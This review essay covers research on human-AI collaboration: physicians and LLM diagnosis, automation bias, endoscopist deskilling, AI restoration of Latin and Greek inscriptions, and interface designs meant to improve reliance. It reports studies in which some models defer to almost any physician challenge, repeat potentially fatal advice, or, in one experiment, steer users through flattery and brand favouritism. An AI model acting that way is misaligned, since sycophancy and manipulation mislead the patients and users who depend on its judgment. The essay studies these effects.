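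All 21 configurations included the right diagnosis more often when given the expert's input, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The misleading input lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points, and the decline was statistically significant in 14 configurations. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points when it answered without reasoning first, and by 1.7 to 4.4 points when it reasoned more.

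These averages don't show that a physician's input does more good than harm. The expert's list already contained the right diagnosis, so a model could gain by copying it, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge. A physician who has thought of the right diagnosis learns little when the AI lists it too. The physician benefits only if the AI helps them choose among the possibilities, and all 21 configurations did put the right diagnosis first more often. The loss is smaller, but it means the AI misses diagnoses it would have found alone, in cases where the physician has missed them too and most needs a second opinion.

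Such cases are common enough to matter. The researchers also used 92 sets of answers that physicians wrote in the earlier trial, and 25 of those sets lacked both the right diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it.

The models also repeated dangerous advice. Of the bad next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% at least once in 20 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11.1%. Keeping only the steps that a model gave in more than half of its attempts reduced the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the experts' helpful steps.

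An even simpler remedy was to add a statement that the physician was not confident in their reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash then found the right diagnosis about as often as they did alone, and they still benefited from expert input. The statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Doctors who are confidently wrong are unlikely to add such a statement themselves, although a hospital could add it to every message.

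### Models that give way in an argument

Physicians can also argue with an AI after it has answered. Lopez and colleagues asked each model to choose a final diagnosis, then had a simulated physician challenge it. The physician argued for the right diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one when the model was right. The two resulting measures are RAIR and RSR with the roles reversed, since the model is now the one deciding whether to change its answer.

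| Model | Accepted a good correction | Kept the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 54% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26% | 94% |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 12% | 93% |

The first two models agreed with almost anything, so their agreement gave the physician almost no information. The last two rarely changed their answers, which makes them more useful as a check on a mistaken physician but harder for a physician to correct when they are wrong. More reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to change its answer whether the physician was right or wrong, which is not the same as making it better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

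The way the physician argued also mattered, but its effect differed between models, so an approach that works well with one can backfire with another. GPT-5 without reasoning switched from a correct diagnosis to the physician's wrong one in 46% of cases when the physician gave reasons and 17% when the physician merely asserted it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 43% with reasons and 74% with a bare assertion.

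Physicians who notice a model deferring to them may become suspicious of it. It is harder to detect when the AI has copied their diagnoses into what it presents as its own analysis. Lopez and colleagues recommend that physicians get the AI's opinion before telling it their own, at least with models that agree easily. Physicians could still guard against anchoring on the AI by writing down their diagnosis first and giving the AI only the case. Some participants in the AI-second group did this by mistake when they forgot to paste in their answers.

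### Studies of mutual adaptation

In mutual adaptation, the physician's answer changes the AI's, and the AI's answer then changes the physician's. Experiments rarely record both effects. The simulation with case records measured how models responded to physicians, but it included no physicians who could respond to the models. Most of the studies of radiologists measured how people responded to an AI suggestion they could not change.

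*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on how people and AI systems adjust to each other, from medicine to robotics. In 23 of them neither side adapted, in 20 only one did, and in seven both did. Only 11 followed people beyond a single episode. The reviewers chose works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, so seven in 50 is not an estimate for the whole field. The share where both sides adapted is probably lower among all studies of AI advice, because the reviewers were looking specifically for adaptation.

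The trial by Everett and colleagues captured influence in both directions, but only within single cases. Physicians started a new conversation for each case, so the AI carried nothing over from the previous one. Over months of use, a physician might learn which of their habits an AI tends to repeat, or might come to overvalue its agreement. Their standards for a good answer could also change. A one-hour session with six written cases is too short to show any of these changes.

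## Physicians whose patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A physician who uses an AI for months will see some of its advice turn out badly. This may not be enough to make them rely on it less, since most of the students whose chatbot had just been wrong four times in a row still followed it on the next question.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from outcomes that contradict an AI. They recruited 223 people online who said they worked as doctors, with more than ten years' experience on average. The physicians imagined treating 60 patients, one at a time, for an invented disease with a drug still in development. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

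The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. For 105 of the physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. For the other 118, 70% recovered whether or not they took it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct rating.

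| Drug | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians gave the drug far more often to patients with the favourable label, and after 60 outcomes they still believed it worked better for those patients. They also rated the ineffective drug almost as highly as the one that worked.

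### How the label shapes the evidence

A physician who believes the AI's labels mostly treats the patients labelled highly sensitive. That choice determines what the physician can learn, because the physician sees each patient's outcome only with the drug or only without it. When the drug worked, physicians left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, so they saw very little of how those patients did without it.

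The label can then seem to come true. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 highly sensitive patients would recover and about 14 of the 30 less sensitive ones, only because more of the first group got the drug. If the physicians had treated everyone, about 21 patients in each group would have recovered. A physician who looked only at which patients got better would conclude that the AI was right.

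A drug that doesn't work can't produce that difference, but it can still seem to help. The table below shows what a typical physician in that experiment would have seen, with numbers based on the average treatment rates and rounded to whole patients.

| AI's label | Treated and recovered | Treated, did not recover | Untreated and recovered | Untreated, did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 16 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
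| Less sensitive | 8 | 3 | 13 | 6 |

Altogether, 24 of the 34 treated patients recovered (71%), as did 18 of the 26 untreated patients (69%), so the drug made no real difference. But a physician who looks only at treated patients sees about seven in ten recover and may credit the drug. The physician also sees twice as many successes among the highly sensitive patients, because more of them got the drug. The patients who recovered without the drug are the evidence that it is useless, and only five of them were labelled highly sensitive.

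Seven untreated patients are also too few for a reliable comparison. If the true recovery rate is 70%, four or fewer of the seven will recover about a third of the time, making the drug look at least 13 percentage points better than no treatment. Six or seven will recover about as often, making the drug look harmful. Samples this small would lead some physicians to overrate the drug and others to underrate it, but the average rating was much too high.

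The physicians probably gave too little weight to the untreated patients they did see. In both experiments, their ratings for highly sensitive patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The ratings hardly depended on whether 20% or 70% recovered without the drug. The apparent accuracy of the 51.0 rating in the first table is probably a coincidence, since physicians gave the useless drug 47.2 for the same group.

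A lack of evidence can't fully explain the mistake either. With the useless drug, physicians left about 19 of the 30 less sensitive patients untreated, enough to notice that most recovered anyway. They could also have questioned the label by comparing only treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. But that would have required keeping track of dozens of outcomes that arrived in random order, which is hard without writing them down.

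Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias led physicians to accept the label, confirmation bias led them to use the drug where they expected it to work, and seeing many treated patients recover then gave them an illusion of cause and effect. In support of this, physicians who gave the drug to more of the less sensitive patients also rated it more highly for that group. The correlation was 0.40 when the drug worked and 0.57 when it was useless. But the correlation could also arise because physicians who thought the drug was working continued to prescribe it.

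### Was it reasonable to follow the label?

Following the label was sensible for the first few patients, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been a reasonable response to that uncertainty, especially for people trained to follow established protocols. This defence is less convincing for the final ratings, because by then the physicians had seen 60 outcomes.

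Physicians who had the working drug rated the AI's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average, but the ones who considered it more reliable did not give the drug significantly more often. This is another sign that trust in an AI and reliance on it can differ.

The AI's labels may not have caused the whole error. No group of physicians saw the patients without labels, and people often overrate useless treatments for illnesses from which most patients recover anyway. The label's effect is the gap of about 20 points between the ratings for the two groups. The same researchers had earlier found a similar gap among lay people who were not told that the labels came from an AI, so a label from another source might have misled the physicians just as much.

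In a real clinic, physicians would know more about the disease and have more than two options, but outcomes might take months to appear. Physicians also couldn't easily test the label properly, because that would mean withholding the drug from some patients expected to benefit, which is normally done only in a clinical trial.

### Mistakes that outlast the AI

People may go on making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested this on students and online volunteers, who judged whether simulated tissue samples were diseased. Each sample was a pattern of dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. People working alone made few mistakes. The AI always misclassified samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light, but was right about every other mixture.

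In an experiment with 199 volunteers, those who had the AI's advice misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for those working alone. After the researchers removed the AI, the first group's error rate fell to 18%, still well above the other group's 5%.

The volunteers also judged new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. Those who had used the AI put 58% of these samples in the category that matched its earlier mistake, compared with 43% for those who had not. The former users may therefore have learned the AI's rule, since just looking less carefully should not have shifted their guesses in that direction.

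A further experiment had 197 volunteers classify samples with and without the AI, and varied which came first. People who began with the AI misclassified 37% of the problem samples with its help and 33% after losing it. People who began alone misclassified 7%, but this rose to 37% once they had the AI, so practising alone first did not protect them. About 81% of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

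People can notice that an AI makes mistakes and still fail to recognise individual ones. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students who had no information about the AI's accuracy later estimated that it had been wrong 22% of the time, when the true figure was 17%. They still followed its wrong advice more often than students who had been given an accuracy figure. A warning beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong reduced errors on the problem samples from 29% to 13%. After the AI was removed, the error rates were 19% without the warning and 7% with it, but this difference was not statistically significant. In a later experiment, people who received a more general warning still made more errors than people who never used the AI.

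There is less evidence about clinicians. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out what the model was responding to. This could improve their decisions if the model's criteria are better than their own, but they could pick up a flawed rule in the same way.

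### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

Using an AI might also make physicians worse at working without one by giving them less practice or making them look less carefully, even if it doesn't teach them any particular mistake. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect among endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. During a colonoscopy, they look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

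In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marked suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, it was switched on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience.

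| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex and occurred in all four centres. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancerous, did not fall, but advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a change.

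The bottom row makes the result harder to interpret. After the AI's introduction, endoscopists found more adenomas with it on than off. But even with it on, they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before its introduction, although that difference could be due to chance. The endoscopists may have become less attentive, with the AI only partly making up for it, or something else may have changed, such as the patients or the working conditions.

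Working conditions changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier endoscopists may have spent less time inspecting each bowel, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and the reason affects how likely a patient is to have an adenoma.

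Chance may have exaggerated the decline at some centres. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. An unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, with or without AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the patients examined without AI in the second period had been randomly assigned to that group. Even so, random assignment would not make them comparable with patients examined before the AI was introduced.

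Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But their experience also makes it less likely that AI caused them to lose skill. If AI did cause the decline, it seems more likely to have changed their attention. An endoscopist who expects marks on the screen may search less actively, even when the AI is off. In a laboratory study by Troya and colleagues, people moved their eyes less when they watched colonoscopy videos with AI help, though this shows only what happens while the AI is on.

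van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, propose a more favourable interpretation, "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who can count on an AI to spot growths may practise this less and concentrate on other things, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. The study did not measure whether they had improved at any of these. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as a source of hypotheses that still needed proper trials.

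If the effect is real, it also makes the evidence that AI helps harder to interpret. A review of 20 randomized trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points compared with unaided colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI may have made the doctors in those trials worse at the unaided examinations, which would make its benefit look larger. Zhou replies that one would first have to check whether the doctors doing the unaided examinations in each trial had used the AI at all. The same problem could affect any study that compares experts with and without AI after they have become used to it.

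### Later studies of endoscopists

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so it didn't need a laboratory to confirm that the polyp was an adenoma.

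The six experienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven inexperienced endoscopists went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Three endoscopists in each group had lower rates at the end than at the start, and the others had higher or similar rates.

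For the experienced group, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a small rise. This makes a lasting decline as large as the Polish one unlikely, though a smaller one is still possible. The results for the inexperienced group are less informative because its members were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period.

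The two studies may not conflict. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once endoscopists stop using the AI. Such a temporary decline would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill, but it would still matter in a hospital where the AI is available only on some days or in some rooms.

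Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the AI's introduction. The endoscopists who found the most adenomas improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal". But endoscopists may improve over three years for many reasons, and those gains could hide some harm from AI. Sánchez, whose search for studies ran until August 2026, found only the Polish study on this question and rated it an early signal. The Norwegian and Okumura results make the case for lasting deskilling look even weaker.

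Endoscopists are unlikely to notice such a decline themselves. A missed adenoma looks the same to them as a healthy bowel, and it may take years to become a cancer, if it ever does. A fall from 28% to 22% means they detect adenomas in about one fewer patient out of every 17, which only shows up when someone adds up the results of hundreds of examinations. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI switched off.

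## Historians restoring and placing Latin inscriptions with AI

Epigraphers are historians who specialise in inscriptions. They restore missing letters, estimate a text's date, and work out where it came from if someone has moved it. Radiocarbon dating doesn't work on stone or metal, so they depend largely on parallels, which are other inscriptions with similar wording or a similar purpose. For example, if thousands of Roman texts contain the phrase *pro salute* ("for the health of"), an epigrapher who finds *salute* after a gap can make a good guess that the missing word is *pro*. Epigraphers seldom find out whether a restoration was right, because the broken piece is usually lost.

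Epigraphers find parallels from memory and by searching databases for exact strings of letters. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) points out that a small difference in the search can make them miss a relevant text.

*Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (2025), a paper in *Nature*, introduced Aeneas, an AI model for Latin inscriptions that Google DeepMind developed with several universities. A historian types in the surviving text, marks the gaps and gets back:

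- a ranked list of possible restorations
- a chart of how likely each date is
- the most likely of 62 Roman provinces
- a ranked list of parallels from a collection of about 176,000 inscriptions

To find parallels, Aeneas converts each inscription into a set of numbers that reflects its wording, date and origin, then searches for inscriptions with similar numbers. Two texts can therefore match without sharing an exact phrase. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), the right restoration was among the model's top 20 suggestions for 73% of gaps of up to ten letters, and for 58% when the length of the gap was unknown. Aeneas identified the right province for 72% of inscriptions.

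### Two students and a Greek model

The same team had already built Ithaca, a model for Greek inscriptions, and tested it in 2022 with two graduate students of ancient history. The researchers hid one to ten letters of undamaged text, and the students tried to restore them, first with only a collection of other inscriptions to search and then with Ithaca's top 20 suggestions.

The table gives the share of gaps restored exactly and the character error rate. The character error rate is the number of letters one must change, add or remove to correct the restoration, divided by the length of the gap.

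| Who restored the text | Exactly right | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 25.3% | 59.6% |
| Ithaca alone (first suggestion) | 61.8% | 26.3% |
| Students with Ithaca | 71.7% | 18.3% |

The students and Ithaca did better together than either did alone, a result known as complementarity. But there were only two students, and they averaged 50 restorations in two hours, which is less than two and a half minutes per gap. An established specialist with a whole afternoon might do much better than the students' 25%. Assael and colleagues warn against reading the result as a direct contest between historians and a machine.

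### Twenty-three historians with Aeneas

To test Aeneas, researchers recruited 23 historians who regularly work with inscriptions and used a set of 60 texts. The historians first worked alone, then with either Aeneas's parallels or both its parallels and its predictions. *AI for the ancient world* (Evans, 2025) reports that they ranged from master's students to professors and worked under a time limit.

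ZME Science reports that the historians' character error rate was 39% when they worked alone and 21% when they had Aeneas's predictions, which was also better than Aeneas achieved by itself. Historians with Aeneas also identified the province more accurately than either did alone. For dating, The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist That Can Date and Decode Ancient Latin* gives an average error of 31 years for historians alone, 14 years for historians with Aeneas and 13 years for Aeneas alone, so the historians could have done as well by copying the model's dates.

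The historians considered the parallels a useful starting point for research in 90% of cases. One said the parallels had revealed details they had missed, and another said their own search had been narrower. Even so, Google DeepMind reports that the best results came when historians had both the parallels and the predictions.

The *Nature* paper also reports that the parallels raised the historians' confidence by 44%. This average doesn't show whether the extra confidence was justified, because seeing several similar texts may also make a historian surer of a wrong restoration. Checking this would require comparing how confidence changed for final answers that were right and for those that were wrong. The historians were most accurate when they also had the predictions, so the parallels may have raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

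The order of the stages may also have exaggerated the benefit, because the historians had already spent time on the task when they saw Aeneas's results. A second look helps people taking an exam only a little, but it could help a historian more if they had run out of time while searching for parallels.

### Choosing from a list

Ithaca's first suggestion was right for 61.8% of gaps, and the right answer was among its top 20 suggestions for 78.3%. A historian could therefore improve on Ithaca's first suggestion for about one gap in six by choosing a lower-ranked one. The students' 71.7% is about 60% of the way from 61.8% to 78.3%. The comparison is rough because the students restored only a small part of the full test set and may have thought of some answers themselves.

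For a six-letter gap in one Athenian inscription, Ithaca's suggestions included the Greek words for "alliance", "assembly" and a treaty between a state and a foreigner. All three are common in Athenian political decrees. A historian who knew the circumstances of the decree could choose among them using information that Ithaca didn't have. Ithaca happened to rank the right word, "alliance", first.

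Recognising a good restoration is often easier than thinking of one. A wrong suggestion may break the grammar, be too long for the space on the stone or mention an office that didn't exist at the time. The historian can also check whether the parallels resemble the damaged text. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses had no comparable way to test each one, and many chose the first even when it was wrong. An estimated date is hard to test against the text unless the inscription mentions a datable person or event. This may be why historians with Aeneas did not date inscriptions better than Aeneas alone.

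A historian and a model can do better together than either does alone only if they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar result in medicine. In an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, combining human and AI answers worked best because their errors differed.

Parallels share a weakness with the passages that misled dermatologists, because they come from the same collection that the developers used to train Aeneas. If most surviving examples of a formula come from one province, both the prediction and the parallels will point to that province, and a historian could mistake them for two separate pieces of evidence.

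The developers later built a tool that connects Aeneas and Ithaca to Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, so that historians can ask questions in ordinary language. In *Conversing with antiquity*, Sommerschield, Tsangalidou and Assael describe the tool's explanation of a curse tablet from Bath as close to a scholarly commentary. The tool could make Aeneas easier to use, but historians who use it will need to keep checking the inscriptions themselves. In the study by Irons and colleagues, lay people accepted more wrong answers when they read a model's explanation than when they read the source text.

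### An altar that gives its own date

The *Nature* paper demonstrates Aeneas on an altar from Mainz that a Roman official dedicated to a group of goddesses. *The emperor's new clothes* (2025), a post on the Ninth Legion blog by a writer familiar with the main databases of inscriptions, argues that the altar was a poor choice. The altar is undamaged and names the consuls in office, which dates it to 15 July 211. Aeneas's average estimate was 214. A student could have found the exact date and place by looking the altar up.

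The researchers also deleted the words *loci pro* to see whether Aeneas could restore them. Its first suggestion was to leave a blank, which makes the sentence meaningless, and its second was correct. The blogger adds that *salute* follows *pro* in 2,920 of its 2,976 appearances in one database, so part of the answer was easy. The model's top parallel was a similar altar from the same area, which the blogger thinks an ordinary search would also have found.

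These are good reasons not to be impressed by this example, but a historian can easily correct both of Aeneas's mistakes. Anyone with a list of consuls can change 214 to 211, and anyone who reads Latin can reject the blank and take the second suggestion. It matters more whether Aeneas finds useful parallels that a careful database search would miss. Some of the 23 historians felt that it had, but a better test would give another group the same amount of time with the best ordinary search tools.

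Jason Colavito, an independent researcher quoted in The Debrief, gave Aeneas about two thirds of another inscription, a complete first-century text from Germany, and asked it to restore the rest. Aeneas identified the style and approximate date and filled in common words, but was "not even close" on names and numbers. Charles Kuper of the University of Tennessee told The Debrief that many Roman inscriptions are a good fit for such tools because they are formulaic. Names and numbers are the least formulaic parts of a text, and often what a historian most wants to know.

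### Two dates for Augustus's achievements

Historians disagree about when the emperor Augustus composed the *Res Gestae*, a first-person account of his achievements that survives in inscriptions. Aeneas's chart of possible dates had a small peak at 10–1 BC and a larger one at AD 10–20, around the time of Augustus's death in AD 14. The two peaks match the two main scholarly views. Alison Cooley, a co-author of the paper and president of the British Epigraphy Society, says in the University of Warwick's *AI meets antiquity* that Aeneas "hedged its bets".

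A single estimate would have hidden this disagreement. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to dates around 5 BC and 70% to dates around AD 15. The average is about AD 9, which falls outside both ranges. A historian who sees the whole chart can ask which features of the text point to each period. Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription* reports that the *Res Gestae* resembles other Roman texts from both periods.

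The match with the scholarly debate is less useful as evidence of the true date. Aeneas learned to date texts from inscriptions that scholars had already dated, so it may only be reproducing their disagreement. Two peaks could also appear if Augustus, or someone else, revised an older text. The chart is a useful summary of the possibilities, but a historian would need other evidence to choose between them.

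### When the answer key is wrong

The correct answers are more certain for some of the three tasks than for others. When researchers hide letters that survive on the stone, as they did for Ithaca, the right restoration is known. The dates come mostly from earlier scholars' judgements, and many are wide ranges. Ithaca's score counted any average estimate within the range as having no error, so if scholars had dated an inscription to between 300 and 250 BC, estimates of 295 and 255 BC would have scored the same.

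Sometimes the earlier judgement that an AI is scored against is probably wrong. Scholars long assumed that Athenian public documents with an old form of the letter sigma must date from before 446/5 BC. In 1990, photo-enhancement and laser scanning supported redating one such decree from 458 to 418 BC, and historians later redated others. The database that Assael and colleagues used still gave the old dates for a group of disputed decrees. They trained a version of Ithaca without these texts, and its average estimate was 421 BC. Its estimates were about five years from the newer dates, compared with 27 years for the database. Scored against the database, Ithaca would have done badly on these decrees because its estimates were closer to current scholarship. But the developers knew about the newer dates when they chose this example, and Ithaca could have learned from other texts that scholars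 had already redated.

Epigraphers put the letters they restore in square brackets and warn against "history from square brackets", which means treating a guess as if it were on the stone. The developers left earlier scholars' restorations in Ithaca's training data. Assael and colleagues argue that this isn't circular, because Ithaca offers suggestions for historians to judge, much as another scholar would. That defence is reasonable as long as historians do judge them. If a historian publishes a weak suggestion, the restoration may enter inscription databases, where it could become a parallel for other texts and training data for the next model.

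The developers also designed and ran the studies with historians, and several epigraphers who praised Aeneas are co-authors. An independent group might have chosen different texts or given the historians more time.

### Combinations that do worse than the better partner

Complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone, is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

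People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people classified 81% of bird images correctly, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, an AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

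The students who used Ithaca are an exception. Alone, they were far less accurate than the model, but with its suggestions they did better than it did, probably because finding missing words unaided is a poor test of how well someone can choose among suggestions. Another possible reason is that restoring a text is partly open-ended, and in the 2024 analysis human-AI combinations did better on open-ended tasks, such as writing, than on choices between fixed options. This wouldn't explain the improvement in choosing a province from a fixed list.

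A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that includes chatbots. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Across the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though leaving out unusual experiments reduced this difference to −0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that this was the cause.

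Some people outperform a stronger model by working with it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and attributes successful collaboration to active questioning and checking for errors. Historians do something similar when they compare restorations with parallels.

As models improve, they leave fewer mistakes for historians to correct. *Stoicheia* (2026) compared three models on Greek inscriptions. The first suggestion was exactly right 63.0% of the time for Ithaca, 64.0% for Aeneas and 74.5% for a new model, also called Stoicheia. The two students working with Ithaca scored lower than the new model, at 71.7%, although the texts and scoring were different. To improve on the new model's results, a historian would have to correct some of the roughly one quarter of suggestions that were not exactly right, without replacing too many that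 were.

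## Interface changes tested as ways to improve reliance

Some experts can check an AI's suggestion directly, as when a historian compares a suggested restoration of an inscription with the grammar of the text and the space on the stone. Where experts have no such check, designers can change the interface, for example by delaying the AI's answer, adding a warning or showing how confident the AI is. These changes may help people tell good advice from bad, or they may only make people more cautious about all advice.

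RAIR and RSR together show which of these has happened. In the invented example of 100 cases, the expert accepted 60% of the AI's good corrections (the RAIR) and 30% of its bad ones (100% minus the RSR of 70%), a gap of 30 percentage points. Someone who switched at random would have a gap of zero. The table shows what two imaginary changes to the screen might do.

| Screen | RAIR | RSR | Gap | Right answers out of 100 |
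|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 70% | 30 points | 79 |
| More caution | 40% | 90% | 30 points | 77 |
| Better discrimination | 70% | 80% | 50 points | 82 |

With more caution, the expert gives up one right answer instead of three, which would look like a success in a study that counted only those answers. But the expert also rejects four more good corrections and ends up slightly worse off. The gap is only a rough guide, because people may hold on to a right answer more firmly than a wrong one regardless of the advice.

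In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interface changes improved appropriate reliance seven times, worsened it five times and had no clear effect six times.

### Cognitive forcing

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people seldom analyse each AI suggestion and instead decide whether to follow it based on a general impression of how good the AI is. An interruption at the right moment might make people think about the case itself.

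The researchers tested this on 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of meals. They compared three forcing designs with screens that immediately showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation. In one design, people answered before they saw the suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they had to click a button to see it.

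| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (implied) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. The bottom row of the table, calculated from the other two, suggests that it also lowered accuracy by about 5 points where the AI was right. Accuracy rose by 19 points where the AI was wrong, but right suggestions were three times as common, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Even with forcing, people were far less accurate on cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

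The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for a first answer over making people wait. People who enjoy effortful thinking (high "need for cognition") benefited more from these designs. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers that got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. For other participants, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

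Forcing designs have failed in a setting closer to expert work. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with a biased AI. Three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's biasing effect, particularly among people with low need for cognition. One likely reason is that extra thought helps only when people have information they can check the AI against. Someone who looks at a photograph of a meal for another 30 seconds may notice the rice, but a patient's file doesn't show whether a prediction of violence will come true.

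Changing the form of the advice did help with a similar problem. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call for medical or police help in mental health crises. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the case and left the action to them, their decisions stayed unbiased. The flags had less influence than the recommendations, which helps when the AI is biased but could lead people to miss useful advice from a good one.

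Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without any help, people went along with 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of steering lowered this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. With 30 people per group, these results don't show whether writing a reply helped or did harm. The experiment measured only recommendations that people should have resisted, so it can't show whether the warnings put them off good ones.

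### The cost of checking

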